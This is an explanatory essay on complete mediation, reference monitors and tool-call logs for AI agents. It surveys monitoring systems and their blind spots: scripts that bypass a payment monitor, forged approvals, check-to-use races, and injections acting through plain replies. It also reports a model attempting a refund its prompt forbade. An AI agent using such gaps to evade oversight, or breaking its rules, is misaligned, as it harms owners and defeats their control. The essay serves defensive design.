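# Complete mediation and what tool-call logs can guarantee about AI agents

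## Agents, tool-call logs and the 1972 reference monitor

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that every attempt to use a protected resource must pass a check that can block it. The principle grew out of work on shared military computers in the early 1970s, especially Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force. It is now relevant to AI agents, which are language models that companies let pay invoices, edit files and send mail. The usual evidence that such an agent behaved is a log of the actions it requested. The quality of that evidence depends on whether everything that matters passed through the point where the logging happens.

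### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no notion of an action. To act, it needs a second program, the *harness*, which runs the model and executes the tool calls in its output.

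The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model replies with an ordinary answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness reads the call, performs the operation (such as a database query or a file write), adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

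Coding agents produce records of their tool calls as a by-product of running. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the model asks to read a file, Codex adds an item to the conversation with the tool's name (here `shell`), the command, the working directory and an identifier. When the command finishes, Codex adds a second item with the same identifier and the output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A *log* is any such ordered record of the calls or events that passed the point of recording.

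Logs differ in how much they record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommend recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. They leave out arguments and results unless the developer opts in, because these may contain sensitive information. A payment log with those defaults would show that the payment tool ran three times, but not the amounts it paid.

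An *effect* is a change outside the agent, or a disclosure to another party, that the agent's activity causes, such as money leaving an account or a file reaching a stranger. A *path* is any route by which the agent can cause an effect. Both definitions depend on what counts as part of the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments that agents cannot break, includes the model, the code that drives it and any process they start. This boundary is right because a tool call can start a program that keeps running long after the call returns. If that program moves money out of a bank account, the agent has caused the effect, even though the model never issued a call for it.

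### Eight calls in one afternoon

Take an office agent with five tools: `read_file`, `request_approval`, `pay_invoice`, `send_email` and `run_command`. Its owner has set it three rules.

- R1: no payment without an earlier approval.
- R2: payments total at most 2,000 euros.
- R3: no customer file goes to an outside address.

One afternoon's log looks like this.

| No. | Tool | What the call asked for |
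|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file` | the list of open invoices |
| 2 | `request_approval` | first invoice, 400 euros (granted) |
| 3 | `pay_invoice` | first invoice, 400 euros |
| 4 | `request_approval` | second invoice, 340 euros (granted) |
| 5 | `pay_invoice` | second invoice, 340 euros |
| 6 | `request_approval` | third invoice, 600 euros (granted) |
| 7 | `pay_invoice` | third invoice, 600 euros |
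| 8 | `run_command` | start a script |

No call in the log breaks a rule. Each payment follows its own approval, the payments total 1,340 euros, and there is no `send_email` call that could violate R3.

We can't conclude from the log that the agent kept the rules, because line 8 records running a script, and a script can do whatever the account it runs under can do. Anthropic similarly describes Claude Code as able to run any command the user could run. If the bank password is in a configuration file on the office machine, the script can pay a fourth invoice of 5,000 euros without approval, which breaks both R1 and R2. If the agent's account can read the customer folder and the network is open, the script can upload the folder to a stranger's server, which breaks R3 without sending an email. The log would have the same eight lines in either case, and also if the script only renamed some scanned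 receipts and exited.

Even a badly written script can cause this, with no scheming model involved, if it repeats a payment because the bank's reply was lost on the network.

An auditor can sometimes find out what the script did by reading it, but not if the file has changed since it ran or if the script took its instructions from a server that now sends different ones. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the boundary of the agent's machine, notes more generally that a monitor at the layer where the harness dispatches tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. Line 8 records that a script started but not what it went on to do.

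Recording an effect is different from being able to stop it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, draws this distinction for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel. Mediating a system call means intercepting and evaluating it before the kernel executes it, so that a denied operation never takes effect. An observer reacts only after the event has happened. *Complete mediation* therefore means that every effect in a declared class, such as payments, goes through a check that can stop it beforehand, while *complete observation* requires only a record of every such effect.

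Some of Anthropic's own tools allow observation without mediation. Web searches and code executions can run on the company's servers, and Anthropic explains that they have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the response listing them. The program can therefore log these operations but cannot refuse them. In the office, complete observation of payments would let the owner audit R2 at the end of the day, but keeping the total under 2,000 euros requires mediation. A harness that checks and records `pay_invoice` calls but lets a script run freely on a machine with the bank password provides neither complete observation nor mediation of payments.

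### The malicious user

The Air Force had a version of this problem in 1972, when it wanted people with high security clearances and people with none to share a computer that held classified data. The usual defence was to clear every user for the most secret item on the system and control physical access to the machine. This was expensive, and two Air Force commands estimated in the second volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that less than one per cent of the data in their planned systems would be classified.

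The panel worked from February to September 1972 under Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve University, with James Anderson as deputy chairman. It decided that the central unsolved problem was the malicious user, its term for a person with legitimate access to the machine who can write and execute arbitrary programs and tries to turn them against the operating system. Restricting access to the machine does not stop someone who already has it. The controls in existing systems caught mistakes but did not stop attacks because, as Anderson puts it, their designers had considered only a benign environment, in which apparent violations were accidents.

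An agent with a `run_command` tool is in the position of the panel's "malicious user", whatever its intentions, because it has an account and can run programs that nobody has inspected. The panel chose that term partly to avoid futile arguments over an individual's motives, since, as Anderson remarks, the defence is the same against a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee. Likewise, an argument that holds for arbitrary programs holds for a deceptive model, a model that an attacker has tricked with a planted instruction, and a clumsy script.

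The panel proposed restricting a running program to the data and other programs that some outside authority has permitted to the user on whose behalf it runs. Anderson calls this idea the *reference monitor*, where a "reference" is any attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device. The hardware and software that implement it are called the reference validation mechanism. Anderson credits earlier work by Butler Lampson and by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, and uses Graham and Denning's access matrix as a simple model of what the monitor consults. Each row of the matrix is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file or a device. The cell where they meet lists what the subject may do to the object, such as read, write or execute it, and is empty if the subject has no access.

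For the office, the access matrix would have a row for the agent and columns for the bank account, the customer files and the outside network. The matrix fits R3 fairly well, since the network cell can be left empty for any process that can read customer files. It fits R1 and R2 badly because a cell doesn't record past events. A cell can hold "may pay", but "may pay if the sum so far plus this invoice stays within 2,000" needs a running total. A monitor can keep that total, but a single payment that bypasses the monitor makes it wrong from then on. If the script has paid out 500 euros this way, the true total is 1,840 euros while the monitor's is still 1,340, so the monitor will approve up to another 660 euros and the true total can reach 2,500.

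Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

A check is worthless if a program can alter it. The third requirement supports the other two, because without it nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly in all cases or that it always runs. Some popular safeguards fall far short of this standard. Li and colleagues conclude that rules developers write into a model's prompt, such as "never pay without approval", meet none of the three requirements.

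### What "always invoked" means

Anderson reads the second requirement as allowing a system to suspend the check for some programs. Taken literally, the requirement looks impossible, because every real system contains some program that the check does not constrain, if only the one that starts the machine. The exempt programs count as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof, small enough to analyse, and verified as thoroughly as the monitor itself. The second volume of the study adds that the requirement extends to the operating system.

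Anderson's example of a failure is GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer. The hardware contained a kind of reference monitor, a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, a program had to call on the GCOS III supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. While the supervisor works for a user's program, it is in effect an extension of that user. Most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, in which the machine suspended the bounds check, so the check did not cover what the supervisor did on the program's behalf.

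GCOS III fails the second requirement, and treating the whole system as the reference validation mechanism, so that nothing escapes it, would make it fail the third. Anderson points out that the system and its supporting software contain 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. Several teams had also already broken into it, so it was not tamper resistant. Anderson extends the criticism to every other commercial system then on sale.

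Anderson explains that the designers suspended the check because an operating system has to reach all of memory to do its job, and machines of that generation had just two states, confined and unconfined. Even a harmless service ran unconfined if it had to read or write in the caller's workspace. In most systems, a service routine also could not determine who had called it, so it could not check whether the request was proper. As a remedy, the panel favoured hardware built around descriptors, which are small records of a program's rights that the machine checks at every reference. Most of the operating system could then run with only the rights of the user it was serving, and the part needing full trust would be small enough that people could hope to verify it.

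The office agent closely resembles the GCOS III case. Its payment rules apply to `pay_invoice` but not to anything that `run_command` starts. By Anderson's reading, a script started this way is part of the security apparatus, so it has to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. A script that the agent may have written ten minutes earlier is not tamper-proof in any useful sense. A defender could again reply that the whole office machine is the monitor, but that machine runs far more than 300,000 instructions, which is too many to analyse.

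Products on the market have exemptions of this sort. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools that a user adds from outside servers, and Bolin notes that those tools are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails. Under the 1972 reference monitor concept, each such server is part of the security mechanism for anyone who relies on Codex's restrictions, and they ought to examine it as such. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that access checks are made in individual tools rather than at the process level, so the shell can carry out a file write that the file tool refuses.

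### What the monitor takes for granted

Anderson states that the reference monitor concept takes for granted positive identification of all users at all times, physical protection of the machine, its storage media and its terminals, protection of communications between users and the system, and hardware that works properly or tolerates its own faults. The panel thought existing techniques could deal with most of these requirements, and reported that hardware faults had caused few security problems.

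The assumption that matters most for the office is identification, because R1 depends on the system knowing who granted the approval. If the script can open the manager's mailbox and answer the approval request from there, every payment in the log has an approval and the monitor detects no violation, even though no manager has approved anything. The monitor also takes its permission matrix as given, so even a flawless monitor will let the wrong payment through every time if an entry is wrong. Anderson calls the mechanism a device for containing programs while they run, not a model of secure computing, because other parts of the system must decide what to permit and record that decision correctly.

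### Saltzer and Schroeder's principle

The requirement got its lasting name in 1975 from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT. The third of their eight design principles is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They call it the primary underpinning of a protection system. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, which the service routines of 1972 often lacked.

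Saltzer and Schroeder's first principle is to keep the design small and simple, because mistakes in design and implementation open unwanted access paths that go unnoticed in normal use, when nobody tries to take them. For the same reason, a year of clean logs from the office agent is weak evidence that there is no way around `pay_invoice`. Saltzer and Schroeder do not treat their principles as absolute rules, but they see a violation as a symptom of potential trouble, which the designer should review until it is accounted for or proves unimportant.

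Checking every access takes time, so designers are tempted to check once, remember the answer and reuse it. In their account of complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder want such proposals examined sceptically, because authority can change, and the system must then update every remembered answer. Suppose the office manager approves an invoice at two o'clock, learns at three that it is a forgery and withdraws the approval. If the harness still holds the two o'clock answer, a payment at four satisfies R1 as written, and the log shows an approval followed by a payment.

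Coding agents also save users' approvals. Claude Code lets users list trusted commands in a settings file so that it does not ask about them each time, and Anthropic gives `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, as a typical entry. But `npm test` runs whatever the project's package file defines as the test, and a coding agent can often edit that file. A command the user approved may therefore run different code later, without Claude Code asking again.

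## How a property of the log becomes a claim about the world

The owner of the office agent wants to know whether the agent complied with R1, R2 and R3 that afternoon. The log shows only that its eight requests did. To conclude that the actual payments and disclosures also complied, the owner needs four premises about the system and one about the log. These premises refer to the *effect class*, the declared set of effects that the guarantee covers, and to the monitor, which here means whatever program checks the agent's requests.

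1. *Coverage*: every effect in the class reaches the monitor as an event before it happens.
2. *Binding*: what the monitor checked is what ran, and what it refused did not run.
3. *Translation*: the event describes the effect correctly.
4. *Record*: the log keeps every event, unaltered and in order.
5. *Compliance*: the log satisfies the rule.

If all five hold, the effects satisfy the rule.

The argument is that two lists are the same. The first is the effect trace, which lists every effect in the class in the order it happened, and the second is the log with refused requests filtered out. Coverage ensures that every effect has an event. Binding ensures that the allowed events and the effects match one for one, and translation ensures that each event describes its effect correctly. Record ensures that those events appear in the log in the right order. The filtered log is therefore an accurate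 list of the effects, so any rule that holds of it also holds of the effects, and any violation in it is a real violation.

Some rules need less than an exact match. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents that change over time, requires only that

$$\mathsf{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathsf{Req}(a),$$

where $\mathsf{Eff}(S,a)$ is the set of effects that action $a$ produces in state $S$, and $\mathsf{Req}(a)$ is the set that the monitor verified. Under this condition the log may overstate what happened. That is harmless for R2, since overstated payments only make the total look too high. For R1 it depends on the entry. An extra payment in the log does no harm, but an extra approval, one that the manager never gave, makes a forbidden payment look permissible.

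### Four afternoons with the same log

Each premise about the system can fail while the other three hold. In the four cases below, the log has the same eight lines as before, with payments of 400, 340 and 600 euros, but the agent breaks the 2,000-euro limit in R2.

Coverage fails in the case from the previous section, where the script itself pays a fourth invoice of 5,000 euros. The monitor never receives an event for that payment. Every request it does receive runs as checked, has the effect its entry describes, and is in the log. The log total is 1,340 euros, and the true total is 6,340.

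Binding can fail even if the script is harmless. Suppose the harness puts each checked payment into a queue file, which the bank program reads a minute later. While the third payment is waiting, another program on the machine changes 600 to 1,600. The event correctly described the payment that the monitor checked, but the bank program made a different one. The true total is 2,340 euros.

Translation fails if the developer of `pay_invoice` changes the tool so that it settles everything the office owes the supplier. The agent asks to pay the third invoice, the monitor checks the call, and the tool receives it unaltered. But the office owes that supplier 1,500 euros, so the tool pays that amount and the true total is 2,240 euros. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* separates requested from actual effects because a changed tool or harness may do more than its call suggests.

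Record fails if the disk fills up. Suppose the monitor checks approvals and the owner adds up the payments in the evening. The agent gets approval for a fourth invoice of 900 euros and pays it through the monitor, but the harness can't write the entries and carries on without them. The true total is again 2,240 euros. Order matters too. If the log groups entries by invoice and always lists the approval first, a payment made before its approval will appear to have come after it, and R1 will look intact. Someone might also edit the log on purpose, which raises the separate question of who can write to it.

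The owner can't detect any of these failures by reading the log more carefully, because an afternoon without the failure would have produced the same log. Any test that takes only the log as input gives the same answer for both afternoons, so it is wrong about one of them. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) applies this point to coverage. If a protected effect can occur through an unobserved bypass, traces of the normal route can't distinguish a safe run from an undetected bypass. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes database-style transactions for agents' tool use, argues more generally that a mechanism that can't distinguish a valid history from a violating one can't reliably decide whether an effect should go ahead. Evidence for the first four premises therefore has to come from the system itself, such as its code, permissions and network settings.

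### The gap between check and use

Security researchers call the queue-file problem a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, because the state the system checked has changed by the time it acts. The withdrawn approval in the previous section, which was still stored in the harness at four o'clock, is another example.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this flaw between successive tool calls. An agent may look something up with one call and act on the answer with the next, and the answer can go out of date in between. The paper tests three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the relevant state has changed, and fusing tools so that the lookup and the action are closer together. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, the test set has 66 tasks, and the combined defences cut the share of executed runs with such a flaw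 from 12% to 8%. The binding premise covers every effect in the class, so a system with a flaw in 8% of its runs doesn't satisfy it.

The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. The page can change after the agent picks a target but before the click registers, so the click has a different effect from the one the agent intended. The survey reports that this race condition was exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

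Shell commands can change before they execute, even without an attacker. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measured how often this happens in 47,828 shell calls from 261 production sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Among calls whose backslashes changed, 80.7% ran the wrong action without any reported error. Backslashes affect how the shell splits up a command. `rm -r old\ invoices` deletes one folder called "old invoices", but without the backslash it deletes two items, "old" and "invoices".

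How much this matters for a guarantee depends on where the monitor checks the command. If it checks the model's version, it may approve a command that never runs. It avoids this problem if it reads the command after the last program that could change it. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* requires every protected effect to pass through a single trusted point that refuses by default. That point ties the proposed action and its parameters to the policy, the current state, the requester and a one-time number. With such a check in the office, the bank program would reject the altered payment because 1,600 euros does not match the 600 that the monitor approved.

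### Agent-C: a theorem about calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, prove a result about the compliance premise. Their system, Agent-C, intervenes while the model is still generating a tool call. A developer writes the rules in a small language with predicates such as "before". R1 would be written as a rule that a `request_approval` call with the output "granted" must come before any `pay_invoice` call for the same invoice.

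Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into first-order logic. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and uses an automatic solver to check whether the new trace is compliant, meaning that at least one continuation would satisfy the rules. If the solver finds none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it issues an error call that has no effect on the tools.

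The soundness theorem is that if the trace was compliant and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added is compliant too. The proof is by cases, one for each place where the algorithm can return a call. In every case the solver has already accepted the call, except for the error call, which no rule mentions. A further theorem covers whole runs. If Agent-C ends a run with its marker for a safe ending, the run was compliant at each step.

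On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks.

These results are about calls. Kamath and colleagues define an event as a tool, its arguments, some information about the tool's state just before the call, and the output. They prove that the sequence of such events obeys the rules, and they leave coverage, binding, translation and record to the surrounding system. In their model, only executing a tool call changes the state of the tools, and they assume that no other process modifies it. This is reasonable for a benchmark in which the tools are functions on a database, but false for the office machine. R1 as written concerns `pay_invoice`, so a call to `run_command` complies with it and Agent-C would allow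 the call. The script could then pay an unapproved invoice without contradicting the theorem.

Agent-C can also query the state of a tool, for instance to see how a customer originally paid for an order. An office could use this for R2 by asking the bank for the total paid so far, instead of adding up the payments in the log. Agent-C would then count the script's earlier payments when deciding on the next `pay_invoice` call, but it still couldn't stop the script from paying.

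*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also checks rules against the trace of tool calls. It states in passing the coverage premise that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the tool calls it issues. The paper's experiments include a partial exception. They replayed recorded prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read. Of the attacks the monitor missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others achieved the attacker's goal through the agent's written reply. In customer service, the person reading that reply is an outsider, so an agent can disclose a customer file without calling any tool.

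### Alignment Contracts: from the monitor's output to effects

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) aim to make a claim about effects. Their main example is an agent that tests a client's web servers for weaknesses, so it has to attack some machines and leave all others alone. The client might permit only GET and HEAD web requests to subdomains of example.com, limit the total to 10,000, and allow reports to go only to the operator's dashboard.

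A *contract* expresses such terms as conditions on events, where an event is a network request, a file access or the execution of a program, together with its parameters. An event is admissible if it meets five conditions:

- Its target is in scope.
- The contract allows that kind of effect.
- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- Its cost, added to the cost of everything so far, stays within budget.
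- Any disclosure that the event declares goes to a permitted recipient.

A trace satisfies the contract if every event in it is admissible given the events before it.

The monitor takes a list of proposed events and builds up a list of permitted ones. Write $P$ for the proposals, $\epsilon$ for the empty list, $C$ for the contract and $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ for the monitor's output. The monitor starts with $\mathrm{Run}_C(\epsilon)=\epsilon$, and a new proposal $e$ changes the output as follows:

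$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P\cdot e)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Run}_C(P)\cdot e & \text{if } e \text{ is admissible after } \mathrm{Run}_C(P),\\ \mathrm{Run}_C(P) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The soundness theorem is that $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ satisfies $C$ for every finite $P$. The proof is by induction on the length of $P$. The empty list satisfies any contract because it contains no event that could violate it. Suppose the output so far satisfies the contract and the agent proposes another event. If the monitor refuses the event, the output stays the same and still satisfies the contract. If the monitor allows it, the event was admissible given the earlier ones, so the longer output also satisfies the contract by definition.

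Suppose the contract is R2 and the agent proposes payments of 400, 340, 600, 900 and 500 euros. The monitor allows the first three, for a total of 1,340. It refuses the 900, which would bring the total to 2,240, and allows the 500, which brings it to 1,840. The output never exceeds the limit.

The proof holds whether the proposals come from an honest model, a deceptive one, or a random number generator. An agent may adapt, for example by splitting a payment in two after a refusal, but its proposals still form a finite list, and the theorem covers every finite list. David and colleagues conclude that if the deployed system faithfully implements $\mathrm{Run}_C$, the effects satisfy the contract whatever the agent's internal policy. The *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, then includes the monitor, the points where the system intercepts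 effects, and the contract, but not the language model.

The condition about faithful implementation is what connects the theorem to the world. David and colleagues call it the *Effect Observability Assumption*: every effect in the declared classes corresponds to an event, and the monitor mediates every such event before execution. Despite the word "observability", this is an assumption about mediation, since the monitor must be able to stop the event. They divide it into three obligations for whoever deploys the system:

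- A correct event represents each effect. This combines translation with part of coverage.
- Each event reaches the monitor before execution, and nothing executes after a refusal. This is the rest of coverage, together with the part of binding that concerns refusals.
- The events declare every disclosure that the deployment chooses to model. This is translation for rules like R3.

Record is part of the separate assumption that the monitor works correctly, because the monitor has to keep its history intact to apply the budget.

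Translation can fail even when the monitor intercepts everything. David and colleagues point out that hooks in the operating system's kernel can detect a connection but not whether an encrypted web request is a GET or a POST, so a contract that allows only GET needs a check before encryption. They also exclude information that an agent hides inside a permitted message. If the office agent pastes customer records into an email to a supplier and the event records only "email to supplier", the monitor will not flag it.

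David and colleagues checked the soundness proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check covers the monitor's output, and they list the step from that output to a real deployment as an external assumption. Proof checking cannot show, for example, that the office machine has no second route to the bank.

They also consider what happens when an agent acquires a tool that bypasses the monitor, such as a kernel module. An effect of that tool occurs in the real execution but in no trace that the monitored system can produce. Even one such effect makes the Effect Observability Assumption false, so the theorem no longer applies to the deployment. The agent may still have kept the contract, since the effect might have been permissible, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. David and colleagues therefore require that any newly acquired tool run in a sandbox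 that preserves complete mediation. Inspecting the tool beforehand can't replace the sandbox, because they show that in general no procedure can decide whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect.

### Why a blocking monitor enforces safety properties

The rules in these theorems are mostly of one kind, and Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why for monitors in general. It considers a monitor that watches each step of a running program and terminates the program if the next step would break the rule. Three facts about such a monitor limit what it can enforce.

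The monitor watches one run, so the rule has to be a condition that each run meets or fails on its own, as R2 is. "Outsiders learn nothing about customers from the agent's emails" is not such a condition, because whether an email reveals something depends on whether it would have been different in another run with different customer files.

The monitor also has to judge a run only by the steps taken so far. If those steps break the rule, the monitor must stop the run, even if a later step would have put things right, because the run might end before that step. For example, a rule might require the archive to hold a receipt for every payment. This rule is broken after each payment until the agent files the receipt, so a strict monitor could never allow a payment.

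Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together these facts mean that the rule must be a *safety property*. If a run $\sigma$ violates it, some finite beginning of $\sigma$ already does, and no continuation of that beginning can repair the violation. R1 and R2 are safety properties, and so is R3 if it refers to sending files. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" isn't one, because no finite part of the trace shows that an invoice will never be paid. A monitor that only blocks also can't make a payment happen. Agent-C's language can express rules like "after opening a file, close it". For the same reason, Agent-C has a separate marker for runs that end with such a duty unmet, and its theorem about whole runs excludes them.

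A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. *Kairos* holds an outgoing effect until there is enough evidence to decide whether to release it. A monitor like this could enforce the receipt rule by holding a payment until the agent has filed the receipt. Holding doesn't work when the agent needs the effect's result to continue, as when it requests a web page, so the monitor has to decide on those effects immediately.

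Rules about what outsiders can learn need a different kind of proof. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. The agent is secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. Dongol's main theorem is that any plan is secure in this sense if the tools an injection could call are withdrawn before the agent first reads untrusted content. But the theorem covers only models that make a single call for each injected instruction and obey on a schedule fixed in advance, which excludes models whose decision about when to obey depends on a secret or on the monitor's answers. David and colleagues need no such restriction on the model, because their rules concern one trace at a time.

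Both results depend on mediation. Dongol's machine-checked proofs, about 31,600 lines long, apply only to a system that meets seven deployment assumptions. One is that the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time even if the harness issues several in parallel. Dongol notes that the assumptions fail if the agent runs an unmediated browser.

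Schneider gives a similar warning about a rule much like R3, which forbids sending messages after reading a file. A monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the second state it rejects any event that counts as sending. Deciding what counts is difficult because there may be many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition must include them all. The office, for example, has `send_email` but also a shell that can upload files.

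### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider requires the monitor's input to be correct and complete, and mentions complete mediation as one way to achieve this. He separately requires that the monitor be able to stop the program. An auditor needs only the correct and complete input, so an audit can rely on a weaker coverage premise. The log must record every effect, but it can do so after the effect occurs, as the office's bank statement does with the script's payments.

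A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation shows within a finite time, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), build this limit into the theory by dividing events into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. If an event it can only observe breaks the rule, the monitor detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

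They compare two rules. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent failures or the passage of time, but it can observe both and refuse logins in the meantime, so it can enforce the rule. The other requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Here a tick of the clock causes the violation, and no monitor can refuse a tick. Basin and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three things are true:

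- Every violation is already irreparable at some point that does not end in an only-observable event.
- A computer can decide whether a finite trace is the start of a compliant one.
- The empty trace complies.

For agents this means that a monitor only has to control the event that would complete a violation, not every event the rule mentions. For example, a developer's program may be able to observe web searches on Anthropic's servers but not refuse them. It can still enforce "no email after a web search", because it controls emails. To enforce "no web search after reading a customer file", it would have to withdraw the search tool before letting the agent read the file.

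The same distinction applies to checks on a tool's output. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but they note that this doesn't undo what the tool has already done. For the tool's effects, such a check is therefore an observation.

### Is the assumption too strong to be useful?

A sceptic could say that the theorem follows trivially from the Effect Observability Assumption. If every effect has to pass a correct check, then the effects comply, and the owner of a real machine learns nothing from the theorem.

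The induction is elementary, but the mediation assumption does not simply restate the conclusion, because it refers to no particular rule or model. A system can mediate every payment and still overspend if its contract has no budget. Once engineers have established mediation for payments, they can change the limit or replace the model without redoing that work.

The assumption also shifts the burden of proof to something people can inspect. Without it, the owner would have to show that the model will never request a forbidden payment, whatever text it reads, including text written by attackers. Tests are unlikely to show this, because a model that passed every test might still fail on the next input. In one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule against this in its prompt and tried to make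 the refund anyway.

The assumption, in contrast, concerns things like who can read the bank password, which network connections are open, and what code runs between the check and the bank. An engineer can check and fix these. Finding a route around the monitor refutes the assumption and shows what needs to change, whereas a bad output from a model rarely points to a specific repair.

The inspection is still hard because an office machine runs too much code for a complete analysis. As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses everything is trivially secure, so somebody has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. An inspection can also go out of date. If the owner confines the agent properly today but lets it install an unmediated browser tomorrow, the owner has to inspect the system again, even though the contract, the monitor and the model haven't changed.

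## Which effects the guarantee covers

The coverage premise applies to every effect in a declared class, so whether it holds depends on the class. If the office declares the class as "all `pay_invoice` calls", the harness already provides complete mediation, because it executes those calls itself and can refuse any of them. It does not if the class is "all transfers out of the office's bank account", because the script in line 8 can reach the bank without going through the harness. A vendor who advertises complete mediation without naming a class could mean either, so a buyer would not know what to test.

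Requiring a check on every effect doesn't help, because no system could do it. A running agent draws electricity, heats a processor and slows down other programs on the machine. These are all changes outside the agent, and no monitor can approve them one by one.

The claims made for published systems are limited in scope. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks what agents do on Linux machines, covers only the life cycle of processes and the use of regular files. An Agent-Warden record with nothing suspicious in it is therefore evidence about files and processes but not about network traffic. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE and defines complete mediation as intercepting every "policy-relevant" action before it has an external effect.

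FORGE's guarantee covers only some of the actions that are "policy-relevant" in the ordinary sense. FORGE intercepts actions where the agent's framework dispatches tool calls and in certain web libraries, but code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses it, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge. If the policy forbids sending secrets to outsiders, such a write is relevant to the policy, but the guarantee covers only what is sent through the intercepted tools and libraries.

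### Declaring a class

David and colleagues declare their classes as a finite alphabet, $\Sigma = \{\mathsf{NET}, \mathsf{FS}, \mathsf{EXEC}\}$, and give each class a fixed set of parameters.

| Class | Effect | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| NET | a network request | destination, port, transport protocol, web method where there is one, size in bytes |
| FS | a file access | path, and whether the access is a read, a write or an execution |
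| EXEC | the start of a program | a hash (a fingerprint of the program file) and the arguments |

An event is a tuple $\langle \sigma, p, t, i\rangle$ of a class, its parameters, a time and the identity of the agent. Anything else about the effect is invisible to the monitor, which limits the rules it can enforce. Write $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ for the part of a trace $\tau$ that the monitor can observe, and $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of traces that a rule accepts. The rule is observable if

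$$\mathrm{obs}(\tau_1)=\mathrm{obs}(\tau_2)\implies(\tau_1\in\mathcal{B}\iff\tau_2\in\mathcal{B}).$$

The rule never accepts one trace and rejects another that looks the same to the monitor. For example, NET includes the destination but not the rest of the web address. Requests of equal size for `api.example.com/users` and `api.example.com/admin` therefore have the same parameters, and a client can't forbid only the second with this alphabet.

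The office has a similar problem with R2, because a payment in this alphabet is a NET event addressed to the bank, with no amount. The framework allows new classes, so the office could add a class PAY with the payee, the invoice and the amount as parameters. R2 then becomes a budget of 2,000 on the resource "euros", and each PAY event deducts its amount from that budget.

R1 can't be written directly in the contract language, which takes earlier events into account only through running totals, and a total can't express that an approval came first. The office could enforce R1 by adding a parameter to PAY that records whether the invoice has an approval, and allowing payment only when it does. But the program that fills in the parameter must then look up the approval correctly, so it joins the trusted computing base.

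### One call, several effects

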